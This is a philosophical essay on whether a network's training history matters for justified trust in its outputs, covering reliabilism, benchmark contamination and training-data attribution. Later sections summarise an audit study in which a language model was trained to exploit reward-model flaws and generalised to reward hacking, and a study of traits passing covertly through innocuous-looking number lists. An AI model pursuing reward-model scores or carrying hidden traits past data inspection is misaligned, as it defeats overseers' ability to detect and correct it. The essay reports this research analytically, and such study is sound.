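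In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argued for a view of this kind using cases in which a belief has a bad cause. He imagined Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. Nelson couldn't have been wrong, since a mathematical truth can't be false, but his belief still isn't justified. Goldman concluded that justification depends on what causes or sustains a belief.

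He left open whether someone with a justified belief must know that it is justified, or be able to give reasons for it. A child who knows nothing about optics can be justified in believing that a dog is in front of her. This makes the theory attractive to people who want to rely on a network whose workings they can't follow.

### Memories and eyes

Goldman also draws a contrast that resembles the dispute about training. The Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman* quotes him as calling process reliabilism a "historical" theory, unlike "current time-slice" theories such as coherentism. Under coherentism, a belief is justified if it fits well with the person's other present beliefs.

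Suppose two people are sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and neither remembers why. One read it in an atlas, and the other guessed it as a child and gradually came to feel certain. If their present states of mind are alike, a time-slice theory implies that either both beliefs are justified or neither is, while a historical theory allows that only the atlas reader's belief is justified.

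They look like two networks with the same parameters and different histories, so Goldman's theory seems to favour the inclusive view. But that depends on whether parameters are more like memories or eyes. A process reliabilist can judge whether a person's vision is reliable without knowing how she got her eyes. If a surgeon replaced one of them with an exact copy, she would see just as well. The theory concerns the history of a belief, which needn't include the history of the organ or device that produced it.

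Networks resemble both memory and perception in some ways. A network that has memorised the label of a training photograph is like a person who remembers an answer. But a single weight of 0.37 isn't a belief and can't be true or false, and on a new photograph the network works more like an eye. So a process reliabilist can leave training out of the process that must be reliable, unless she has some reason to include it.

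### One output, several processes

Choosing that process is a familiar difficulty for the theory. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of her window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The events that led to her belief happened only once, but reliability is a tendency, so it has to belong to a type of process that can happen again. The process that produced her belief belongs to many types, and they differ in reliability. Forming a belief by sight is fairly reliable, identifying a tree by the look of maple leaves is probably more reliable, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction is usually unreliable, though here the obstruction was a window.

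The same happens with a network's output. Suppose a hospital trains 100 networks to find fractures in X-rays, using the same code and data but different random starting weights. It keeps one and uses it on a three-year-old's X-ray. The figures below are invented.

| Description of the process | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A run of this network | 92% |
| A run of any network trained this way | 80% |
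| A run of this network on X-rays of small children | 60% |

All three descriptions fit the output. If justification requires 90 per cent, the doctor is justified under only one of them. Only the description with 80 per cent mentions training, so the choice between the inclusive view and the run-only view becomes a choice between types of process.

Describing the process as narrowly as possible would make every correct output justified, even a lucky one. A deterministic network always gives the same answer to the same X-ray, so its reliability on that X-ray is either 100 per cent or zero. A description that mentions training can also be too narrow, or it can be too broad. "Trained this way" may apply to only one network if it includes the starting weights and the order of the data, but it applies to almost every network if it includes only the update rule.

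A sensible doctor would use the figure for small children, because it concerns patients like hers. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, report a proposal by Stefan Buijsman that supports her choice. He argues that a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the actual ones, as long as their range is wide enough to rule out an accidental connection between input and output. The proposal still needs a measure of similarity, since two X-rays may be similar because the patients are the same age or because the same machine took both images.

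Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts and preserve the idea that reliability is what justifies a belief. They consider the prospects "worse than bleak". The doctor's choice shows why the last condition is hard to meet. She prefers the figure for children because it is better evidence about this child, but a theory that selects the process by the quality of the evidence is no longer really about reliability. Conee (2013) reports in *The specificity of the generality problem* that Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs a solution to this problem. Conee disputes this, but the doctor has to decide which figure to use either way.

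### Indicators of reliability

Computational reliabilism applies process reliabilism to the outputs of computers. Durán and Nico Formanek defended it for simulations in *Grounds for trust*, and Durán extends it to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency* (2026). On his definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was generated by a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. She doesn't need to see how the system works inside. She can judge its reliability from indicators such as validation against measurements, the skills of its builders and how other scientists receive its results.

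One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that helped researchers identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán counts it in the system's favour that its builders had included known relations between genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists then pointed out that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. Durán thinks such debates also help a community establish when it can rely on a system.

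He sorts the indicators into technical performance, scientific practice and social processes. For the dispute about training, it is more useful to separate those that cite how people built and trained a system from those that cite only how well it performs:

| Building and training | Performance |
|---|---|
| How people collected and labelled the data | Accuracy on held-out examples |
| Their choice of architecture and hyperparameters | Accuracy on inputs from new settings |
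| The scientific concepts and theories they built in | The system's record in use |
| Their expertise | Agreement of its outputs with independent findings |

Durán's technical indicators fall under both training and testing, so someone can reject the demand for transparency and still want to know a good deal about training. Peters (2024) takes this position in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*. He thinks trust in science depends on norms and outside checks rather than on seeing how a mind or a network works, but he also wants developers to explain their design decisions.

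Durán's main evidence that performance isn't enough is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, was 0.954. Durán reads this as 95 per cent of classifications being correct, which isn't quite the same. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about as good as guessing. They took this to show that the original result didn't come from overfitting.

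Durán objects that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of his face, however well the network scores. Its builders ignored what psychologists and social scientists know about crime. That criticism concerns how they built the network, but one can also criticize the test. It compared the outputs with labels that recorded whether a person had a conviction or was wanted by the police. A network can predict such labels well without detecting any tendency to commit crimes. If the two groups of photographs had also come from different sources, testing on held-out photographs from the same collection wouldn't have revealed the problem.

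Durán's definition is ambiguous in a way that matters for networks with identical parameters. It says that a reliable system "must have been specified, coded, implemented, and maintained" in accordance with the indicators. If this is a strict requirement, a network whose parameters came from a random draw could never justify a belief, even if it matched a carefully trained network exactly and both were right every time. If the indicators are only evidence of reliability, the two networks are equally reliable, and their histories affect only how easily someone can find that out. The second reading fits better with his statement that a reliable system is one whose outputs are mostly true.

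Grote and colleagues worry that computational reliabilism presupposes what it is meant to provide. Some of its indicators rely on experts and a field's established standards, but in medicine and criminal justice people disagree about how much weight to give a network's output. Durán accepts that there is no fixed list of indicators and no general rule for weighing them. Conee and Feldman's demand for a principle therefore applies again, since somebody has to decide in each case whether the training or the test results should count for more.

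### What a fresh test can establish

There is a simple argument that the test results should win. Grote and colleagues imagine that somebody else has proposed a function, and that we only want to know how accurate it is. We collect new examples at random and count how many it gets right. One of the standard results they have in mind, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how misleading the count is likely to be:

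P(|test score − true accuracy| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nδ²),

where N is the number of examples and δ is the size of error we care about. With 1,000 examples, the chance that the score is off by five percentage points or more is at most 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3 per cent.

Training doesn't appear in this formula, so the bound is the same whether engineers trained the network for months or picked its parameters at random. For the officer with two tank networks, 20 correct answers on new photographs made the networks' different origins almost irrelevant. If testing can do this, trust in an output doesn't seem to depend on the training history.

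But the formula applies only if nobody used the test examples to choose the function. Suppose engineers make 1,000 networks that guess at random, and keep the one that does best on 20 test photographs. The chance that a single network gets at least 16 right is about 0.6 per cent, but if the networks guess independently, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is 99.7 per cent. The network they keep will almost certainly score 80 per cent or more, even though it is no better than a coin toss. Someone who sees only the network and its score can't tell this apart from a real success, so she also needs to know how the engineers selected the network.

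This is why engineers set test data aside and, strictly speaking, should use it only once. Grote and colleagues point out that setting aside more examples makes the test more precise but leaves fewer to train on in search of a better function.

Performance on the training data is sometimes good evidence by itself. This depends on the *capacity* of the set of functions that engineers search, which is roughly how much a small change in the data can change the best fit. Moving one point barely shifts the best straight line through many points, but it can greatly change the best degree-five polynomial. If the capacity is low enough for the amount of data, success in training probably carries over to new examples from the same source. Deep networks usually have too much capacity for this guarantee, since they can fit pure noise perfectly in training and then fail on everything new. For them, a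 test on new examples is much better evidence than the training score, but those examples are new only because engineers left them out of the training.

The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same source as the test examples. Grote and colleagues mention that the early symptoms of COVID-19 became less useful for prediction as the virus mutated. A network can also learn a shortcut, such as relying on annotations in the margins of medical images. If the test images have the same annotations, the network will pass the test but may fail at a hospital that doesn't annotate its images.

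Strictly speaking, trust in the network's output should depend on how closely new inputs resemble the test examples, not the training examples. The hospital with clean images could measure the network's accuracy on a sample of them without knowing anything about its training. But no hospital can test the network on every kind of patient or equipment it may have. When an unfamiliar case arrives, a doctor has to judge whether the network's past success is likely to extend to it, and knowing what the engineers trained it on can help.

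### Networks as instruments

People rely on thermometers without testing them at every temperature, so perhaps they can rely on networks in the same way. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, considers this comparison because he thinks a good record isn't enough to justify relying on a network. Networks that do equally well in a test can behave very differently in use, and in many fields rare events are common enough that a test set will miss many of them. He assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, and asks on what grounds.

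Some instruments work through a physical process that connects them to what they measure. In a Geiger counter, a strong electric field crosses a gas. A particle of radiation frees an electron, which frees others, until there is enough charge to detect. The user doesn't need to understand this process. Seventeenth-century astronomers had no adequate theory of refraction, but they had good reason to trust their telescopes once they had established the conditions under which the telescopes worked. Duede thinks a network is different because its output comes from a learned function rather than from a direct causal connection to the world.

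Other instruments, including simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory. To trust them, scientists need to know which principles the procedure uses and when those principles apply. With a neural network, they would need to know the rule it learned, and Duede thinks nobody can know that. He and Kevin Davey call the update rule used in training transparent, but it doesn't reveal the learned rule.

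Duede also denies that scientists can trust a network as they trust an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody has checked the proof. Even if networks had reasons for their outputs, nobody could check those reasons in this way. He concludes that trust in networks needs a new kind of justification, and he hopes that experiments on the networks will provide it. Grote and colleagues complain that he doesn't explain what this justification would be, beyond better tools for interpreting networks.

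An advocate of the inclusive view could reply that training is the causal connection Duede is missing. Real tanks caused the training photographs, and the photographs caused the parameters. Duede mentions in a footnote that scientists calibrate some physical instruments by experiment, but he dismisses the comparison because networks are mathematical functions. That reason is insufficient, because a particular network's parameters have causes even if the function they define does not.

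Still, training can't do everything that the physical process in an instrument does. Mercury expands each time the temperature rises, so a thermometer responds to the temperature at the time of measurement. Today's tank also affects the network's output through the photograph, but how the network responds to the photograph depends on past examples. If today's tank looks like none of them, the causal history of the parameters gives the officer little reason to trust the answer. So even when the network is compared to an instrument, trust in its output depends on how closely new cases resemble old ones.

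### A test with public answers

It is hard to know whether a large language model's training data included a given test, because companies train these models on so much of the public internet. Grote and colleagues doubt whether anyone can still test such a model on unseen data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case in which this doubt was justified. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024 and that developers widely used to compare their models.

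Each problem comes from a real bug that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It doesn't see the tests that check its work, and it succeeds only if the fixed code passes all of them. But the original fixes are public, so they may be in a model's training data.

OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. One problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which its description didn't specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had perhaps appeared around version 4.1 of the software. That was correct, and the information was in the release notes.

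For the audit, OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official repair and up to 15 turns to draw out information from the other model. Another model graded how much specific information each answer revealed, and the strongest cases were also checked to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. Staff then read the strong examples that OpenAI published.

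All three models could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini produced the essential code change and the line numbers where it belonged. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix after seeing a short piece of the description. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

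The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI argues that such gains increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, and it has stopped reporting the scores. Suppose a model solves 400 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If it saw 100 of them in training and solved them all, it solved 300 of the 400 new ones, or 75 per cent. If it saw 250 and solved them all, it solved 150 of the 250 new ones, or 60 per cent. The score is 80 per cent in both cases, but someone who wants to use the model on unfamiliar code should expect worse results in the second.

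OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had seen, so nobody can correct the real scores in this way. A model that can recite a repair may not have relied on it when solving the problem, although OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. The audit is strong evidence that models had seen some of the problems before the test, but much weaker evidence of how much their scores are inflated.

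OpenAI separately found that many of the tests had faults that make a capable model look worse than it is. These faults are unrelated to what the models saw in training. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description, and others checked for features that weren't in the description.

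The 59.4 per cent applies only to those 138 difficult problems, so it comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If nobody could solve these without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the benchmark could score at most about 84 per cent. The two defects also interact, because a model that has memorised the official repair may use the function name that a faulty test requires, and so pass where an equally good programmer who had not seen the repair would fail.

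In February, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same kind of questioning had turned up fewer and milder signs of exposure. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the problems were broken. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests so lenient that incomplete repairs could pass. A benchmark with relatively little exposure can therefore still measure the wrong thing.

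A company that wants a model to repair its private software can judge the model better than someone who has only the published scores, because it can test the model on faults that its programmers fixed after the model's training ended, and can check the tests itself. The company would then need to know little about the training except when it ended, as long as future faults are like the ones in the test.

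## What training records show that the parameters do not

A company that tests a model on its own software can find out how often the model fails, but it can't tell from the scores why the model keeps making a particular mistake. The mistake may come from a few bad examples in the training data. Nobody can identify those examples from the parameters, so the company needs the data and some way to find which examples contributed to the mistake. Researchers call this training-data attribution.

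### Removing one example

The most direct way to measure a training example's influence is to retrain the model without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates this with four second-hand chairs. Three weigh 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 85, 90 and 95 cm high, while the fourth weighs 3 kg and is 60 cm high. A straight line fitted to all four predicts a height of about 95 cm for a 10 kg chair. Without the small chair, the line predicts 100 cm, so the small chair's influence on this prediction is about 5 cm.

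For a network with a million examples, this would take a million retrainings. The *influence function*, an older tool from statistics, estimates the result instead. It gives every example a weight in the training loss, normally 1, and calculates how fast the output would change if the weight of one example changed slightly. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang first applied it to deep networks in 2017. For a model at the minimum of its average loss, the formula is

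I(z) = −∇s(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

- θ is the list of trained parameters, and z is the training example in question.
- s is the output that we want to explain, and ∇s(θ) lists how fast it changes with each parameter.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z.
- H, the Hessian, is a square table of curvatures. It gives the rate at which each slope of the average loss changes with each parameter. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a change in the slopes into the shift of the parameters that would restore the minimum.
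- The raised T means that we multiply matching entries of two lists and add up the products.

Removing z from a set of n examples changes the output by about −I(z)/n.

We can check this on the model y = wx with two examples, A (x = 1, y = 2) and B (x = 2, y = 2). Training to the minimum gives w = 1.2, so the model outputs 3.6 for x = 3. The slope of the output is 3, the curvature of the average loss is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and the slope of the loss on A is −(2 − 1.2) × 1 = −0.8. So I(A) = −3 × (1/2.5) × (−0.8) = 0.96, and removing A should change the output by −0.48. By the same calculation, removing B should change it by +0.48.

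| Output for x = 3 | Estimate | Actual retraining |
|---|---|---|
| With both examples | – | 3.6 |
| Without A | 3.12 | 3 |
| Without B | 4.08 | 6 |

The estimates have the right direction but the wrong size, badly so for B, because leaving out half the data isn't a slight change, whereas removing one example from thousands usually is. The formula also uses only the examples and the final parameters, not the starting parameters or the order of the data, and more data won't fix that. The omission does no harm if the loss has only one minimum, but the loss of a deep network normally has many.

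### Tracing a decision through the updates

*Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) traces a network's reliance on particular words to the training examples that caused it. The researchers first used gradients to find the word that most affected the predicted label, then applied the influence function to that word's effect rather than to the label itself. One network misclassified a film review that said the best way to enjoy the film was to lower one's expectations. It had relied on the word "best", and the researchers traced this to training reviews that used the word as praise, such as "another best of the year selection".

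Their method needs the data but no log of the training. *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (Pfahler and Morik, 2022) uses a log of every change to the weights. A finished weight is its starting value plus all its updates, so one can split what a unit receives from an input into the parts that come from each update and see which updates contributed most. The paper's formula leaves out the starting value. When a 16-layer image network classified a picture as a frog, for example, Pfahler and Morik could show that training pictures of frogs had contributed most to the activity in its 14th layer.

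This worked best when each update came from a single example, but engineers normally average each update over a small batch of examples, which mixes their contributions. Pfahler and Morik therefore built each batch from one class, with some extra pictures to keep the training stable. They could then attribute an update to a class, such as frogs, but no longer to a particular picture.

An example's contribution to the weights also differs from the effect of removing that example. When the one-parameter model was trained on A and then B, once each, A moved w from 0 to 1 and B did not change it. Pfahler and Morik's method attributes the whole output of 3 to A. But without A, B would have moved w to 2, and the output would have been 6.

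Their method comes closest of these to making training part of the run, since it rewrites one multiplication by a weight as many multiplications by updates. But a computer running the network does only the one multiplication. The log is good evidence of how the weights came about, but it doesn't show that the updates are part of producing an output.

### The same example in another training

K and Søgaard tested whether attributions stay the same when engineers repeat the training with different starting parameters or a different order of the data. They used small networks that told a handwritten 0 from a 1, with 1,000 training images and 200 test images. For each test image, they scored the influence of every training image in two networks and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

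| Method | New starting parameters | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the example | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Influence function | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| TracIn, which adds up effects over saved stages of training | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Representer points, which compare activity in the last hidden layer | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The first row is the most troubling, because researchers often judge the other methods by how well they match actual retraining. If the results of retraining change from one training run to the next, a good match on one model is only weak evidence about the next. But part of the disagreement may be noise. The networks were right at least 95 per cent of the time, so removing one image in 1,000 probably changed very little in either.

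The one-parameter model shows that noise can't be the whole explanation. Removing whichever example comes first changes the output, from 3 to 6 if it is A and from 6 to 3 if it is B, while removing the second example changes nothing. K and Søgaard conclude that an example's influence depends on the state of the model and on the other examples.

They proposed averaging the scores over many models. When they compared the averages from two separate sets of 20 networks, most methods were much more stable, but the influence function was not. Retraining without an example improved on the digits but not on a second dataset, of handwritten letters. They also added 100 mislabelled images, each with a small mark. On the digits, every averaged method gave these images more influence than clean ones, but on the letters only three methods did.

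These results concern the link between the training data and the parameters. They show that finding out which examples an output depends on requires knowing the initial parameters and the order of the training examples, as well as the data. They don't address whether training is part of the process that produces the output.

### Have later methods cured the instability?

For some purposes, the instability was less serious to begin with. *Self-influence* is an example's influence on its own loss, and a high value often indicates a wrong label. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) found that self-influence scores were considerably more stable than the scores K and Søgaard measured.

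*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) obtained much better results than earlier methods by predicting how one particular model would have turned out if the data were different. It fixes the starting parameters, the order of the examples and every other random choice, so the output depends only on the weights of the examples. It then calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through every update. Most earlier methods instead predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, and some of the error in that prediction comes from the randomness of training, which no method can remove.

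To test this, they retrained the model many times, each time without a random 1 per cent of the training data, and compared the loss on a test example with their prediction. The correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.96 for a small image network, against 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they trained on instructions and answers, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The method requires small changes in the weights to have smooth effects, and engineers have to modify many standard training procedures to achieve that.

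It also needs a separate backward pass for each output, and each pass takes about as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by using the fact that the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. One pass can therefore measure the influences on a weighted mixture of outputs, and the paper estimates the influences on each output from a few well-chosen mixtures. Its estimates were better than those of existing methods using the same amount of computation, both for an image network and for a language model with 92 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

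Ilyas and Engstrom's method gives nearly exact attributions for one training, but would give different ones for the next. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) account for this variation. They count an example as influential if models trained with it are easy to tell from models trained without it, given how much models vary anyway. They tested this by adding 50 biased answers about Joe Biden to the data for an eight-billion-parameter model. Over 60 per cent of these were among the fifth of the data that their method ranked highest, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, an established method. Across three trainings, which is a small sample, their scores varied 64 per cent less than those of LESS, though some variation remained.

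Work from 2026 suggests that the problem remains open for large language models. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies have found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that ordinary text search outperforms gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and does worse on others. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

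Where attribution works, it is the best practical reason to keep the full training history and not just the data. But it describes the particular training a network went through, not the network's runs. Suppose network A learned from photographs and network B got identical parameters from a random draw. Without photograph 17, A might have given a different answer, while B would have given the same one, because B never learned from any photograph. The two networks are alike in every run, so this difference lies only in how they got their parameters. This fits the two-kinds view well. It fits the inclusive view only if one already thinks that explaining A's output includes explaining its parameters.

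### A model with a hidden objective

An investigator may also want to know what objective a model has learned. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks of the AI company Anthropic and colleagues deliberately gave a language model an objective and asked others to find it. Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws in such reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on documents that described the flaws as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

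Four teams who knew nothing about the objective searched the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three had both the parameters and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it.

This is weaker evidence for the value of training records than it looks, because each team had access to both the data and the parameters or to neither. The successful teams searched the data and also used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The comparison can't show which kind of access made the difference, and with only four teams, the difference may even have come from skill. The data were also unusually helpful because they contained documents that described the flaws in plain English. A model that picks up a bad objective by accident may have no such documents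 in its training data.

Even if the training data made the difference, they did so as evidence about the model, and that doesn't make training part of the process that produces its answers.

### Owls in a list of numbers

The data can also look harmless when they aren't. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards.

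The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. So the numbers' effect on a student depends on its starting parameters, and they don't seem to contain a message about owls that any reader could learn from.

A toy network shows how this can happen. Its "animal" output is v × u × x, and its "number" output is c × u × x. The teacher starts with all three weights at 1, and training on animals raises u and v to 1.1. For x = 1, this raises its animal output from 1 to 1.21 and, because both outputs use u, its number output from 1 to 1.1. Two students then each make one update to imitate the teacher's number output, with a step size of 0.5.

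| | Teacher's start | Another start |
|---|---|---|
| u, v, c before | 1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, −1 |
| u, v, c after | 1.05, 1, 1.05 | −1.05, 1, −1.05 |
| Number output | from 1 to 1.10 | from 1 to 1.10 |
| Animal output | from 1 to 1.05 | from −1 to −1.05 |

Both students learn the numbers equally well, but only the one with the teacher's start moves towards the teacher on animals.

Cloud and colleagues prove that when a student with the same start as the teacher takes a single small step to imitate it, the student never moves in the direction opposite to the teacher's shift, whatever inputs it trains on. To see why for a squared-error loss, let d be the small shift that training made to the teacher's parameters, and J the table of slopes of the outputs that the student will imitate. The teacher's outputs have shifted by about Jd, and the student's parameters move by a positive multiple of JᵀJd.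 Multiplying the two parameter shifts entry by entry and adding up gives a multiple of |Jd|², which can't be negative, as it would be if the shifts pointed in opposite directions. In an experiment, a student that imitated only meaningless extra outputs on images of random noise learned to classify more than half of a set of handwritten digits correctly, provided it shared the teacher's start.

An investigator who read every list of numbers would have no reason to suspect that they had anything to do with owls. She would need to know which model wrote the lists and whether the student started from the same parameters to suspect this. These facts are relevant mainly because they give her a reason to test the student for a trait, which she could also discover by asking it about animals. If their relevance made them part of the process behind the student's answers, the instruction given to another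 model to love owls would be part of it too.

### What an output of 1 stands for

Suppose a doctor has the parameters of a skin-cancer network but no record of how it was trained. For a certain mole, the network outputs 1. She can check every multiplication and still not know whether 1 means "malignant" or "benign". The engineers chose what 1 would mean when they labelled the training photographs.

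She could try the network on moles with a known diagnosis. If it outputs 1 for 90 of 100 malignant moles and 10 of 100 benign ones, she can be fairly sure that 1 means "malignant". But suppose it outputs 1 for 40 of the malignant moles and 60 of the benign ones. It is then right 40 per cent of the time if 1 means "malignant" and 60 per cent if 1 means "benign". The calculations are the same either way, so she cannot tell from them or from the test which answers are mistakes.

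The training labels can determine what an output means, but so can the people who use the network. A clinic may install it in software that displays "malignant" for every 1, and patients will then take a 1 to mean that, whatever the engineers intended. The officer who tested a random network on photographs of tanks had no training labels to use, so she had to decide which output meant "enemy" before she could count its 20 answers as correct. The meaning of an output isn't in the parameters, but it doesn't follow that it is in the training. Labels are one way to set that meaning, and where they did set it, a record of them is evidence of what it is.

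Readers interpret a language model's output using what they already know about the meanings of words. They can find meaning even where nobody put any. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the example of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare this case with an argument that language models don't understand the text they produce.

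### From a model's origin to its understanding

The argument comes from Emily Bender and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that a language model's text isn't grounded in any intention to communicate, "because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". As Grzankowski and colleagues reconstruct it, it goes roughly like this:

1. Coherent text is evidence of understanding only if its producer learned language by working out what other speakers meant.
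2. A language model learned by predicting the next word in a large body of text.
3. So its coherent text is no evidence that it understands anything.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what people think and want because this helps it predict their words. That is especially plausible when companies train it further with a reward model that estimates human preferences. The first premise also assumes that we know what understanding requires, which is still disputed.

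Other critics argue that a model's training already explains its behaviour, so we needn't suppose it has a mental capacity, though they don't claim that the training rules one out. For example, a model may solve logic puzzles because its training text was full of them. Grzankowski and colleagues object that this explanation is compatible with the model reasoning. Predicting the word that completes a syllogism containing "Socrates is a man" is itself a logical task, and a model might come to do it well by learning to reason. They also object that "it was trained to predict the next word" fits any output, so we can't use it to predict a particular one.

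This complaint is justified against the slogan but not against detailed facts about training. Grzankowski and colleagues mention an old riddle about a surgeon who turns out to be a boy's mother. Language models have answered that the surgeon is the mother even in versions where the mother has just died. Someone who knew how often the original riddle appears in the training text could have predicted the mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues also accept that training may explain away a model's reports of conscious experience, since the text it learned from contains so many such reports by humans. They claim only that the arguments from training aren't decisive, and their reply shows this. It leaves open whether any current model understands what it writes.

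If Bender and colleagues were right, two identical models could differ in understanding. One that had learned by talking with people might mean what it wrote, while a duplicate whose parameters were drawn at random would produce the same sentences and mean nothing by them. Whether an output meant anything would then depend on the model's history and could not be determined from its parameters alone. But that history need not be a step in producing the output. Similarly, a banknote is genuine only if the central bank issued it, so even a perfect copy is a forgery, but issuing the note is not part of buying a coffee with it.
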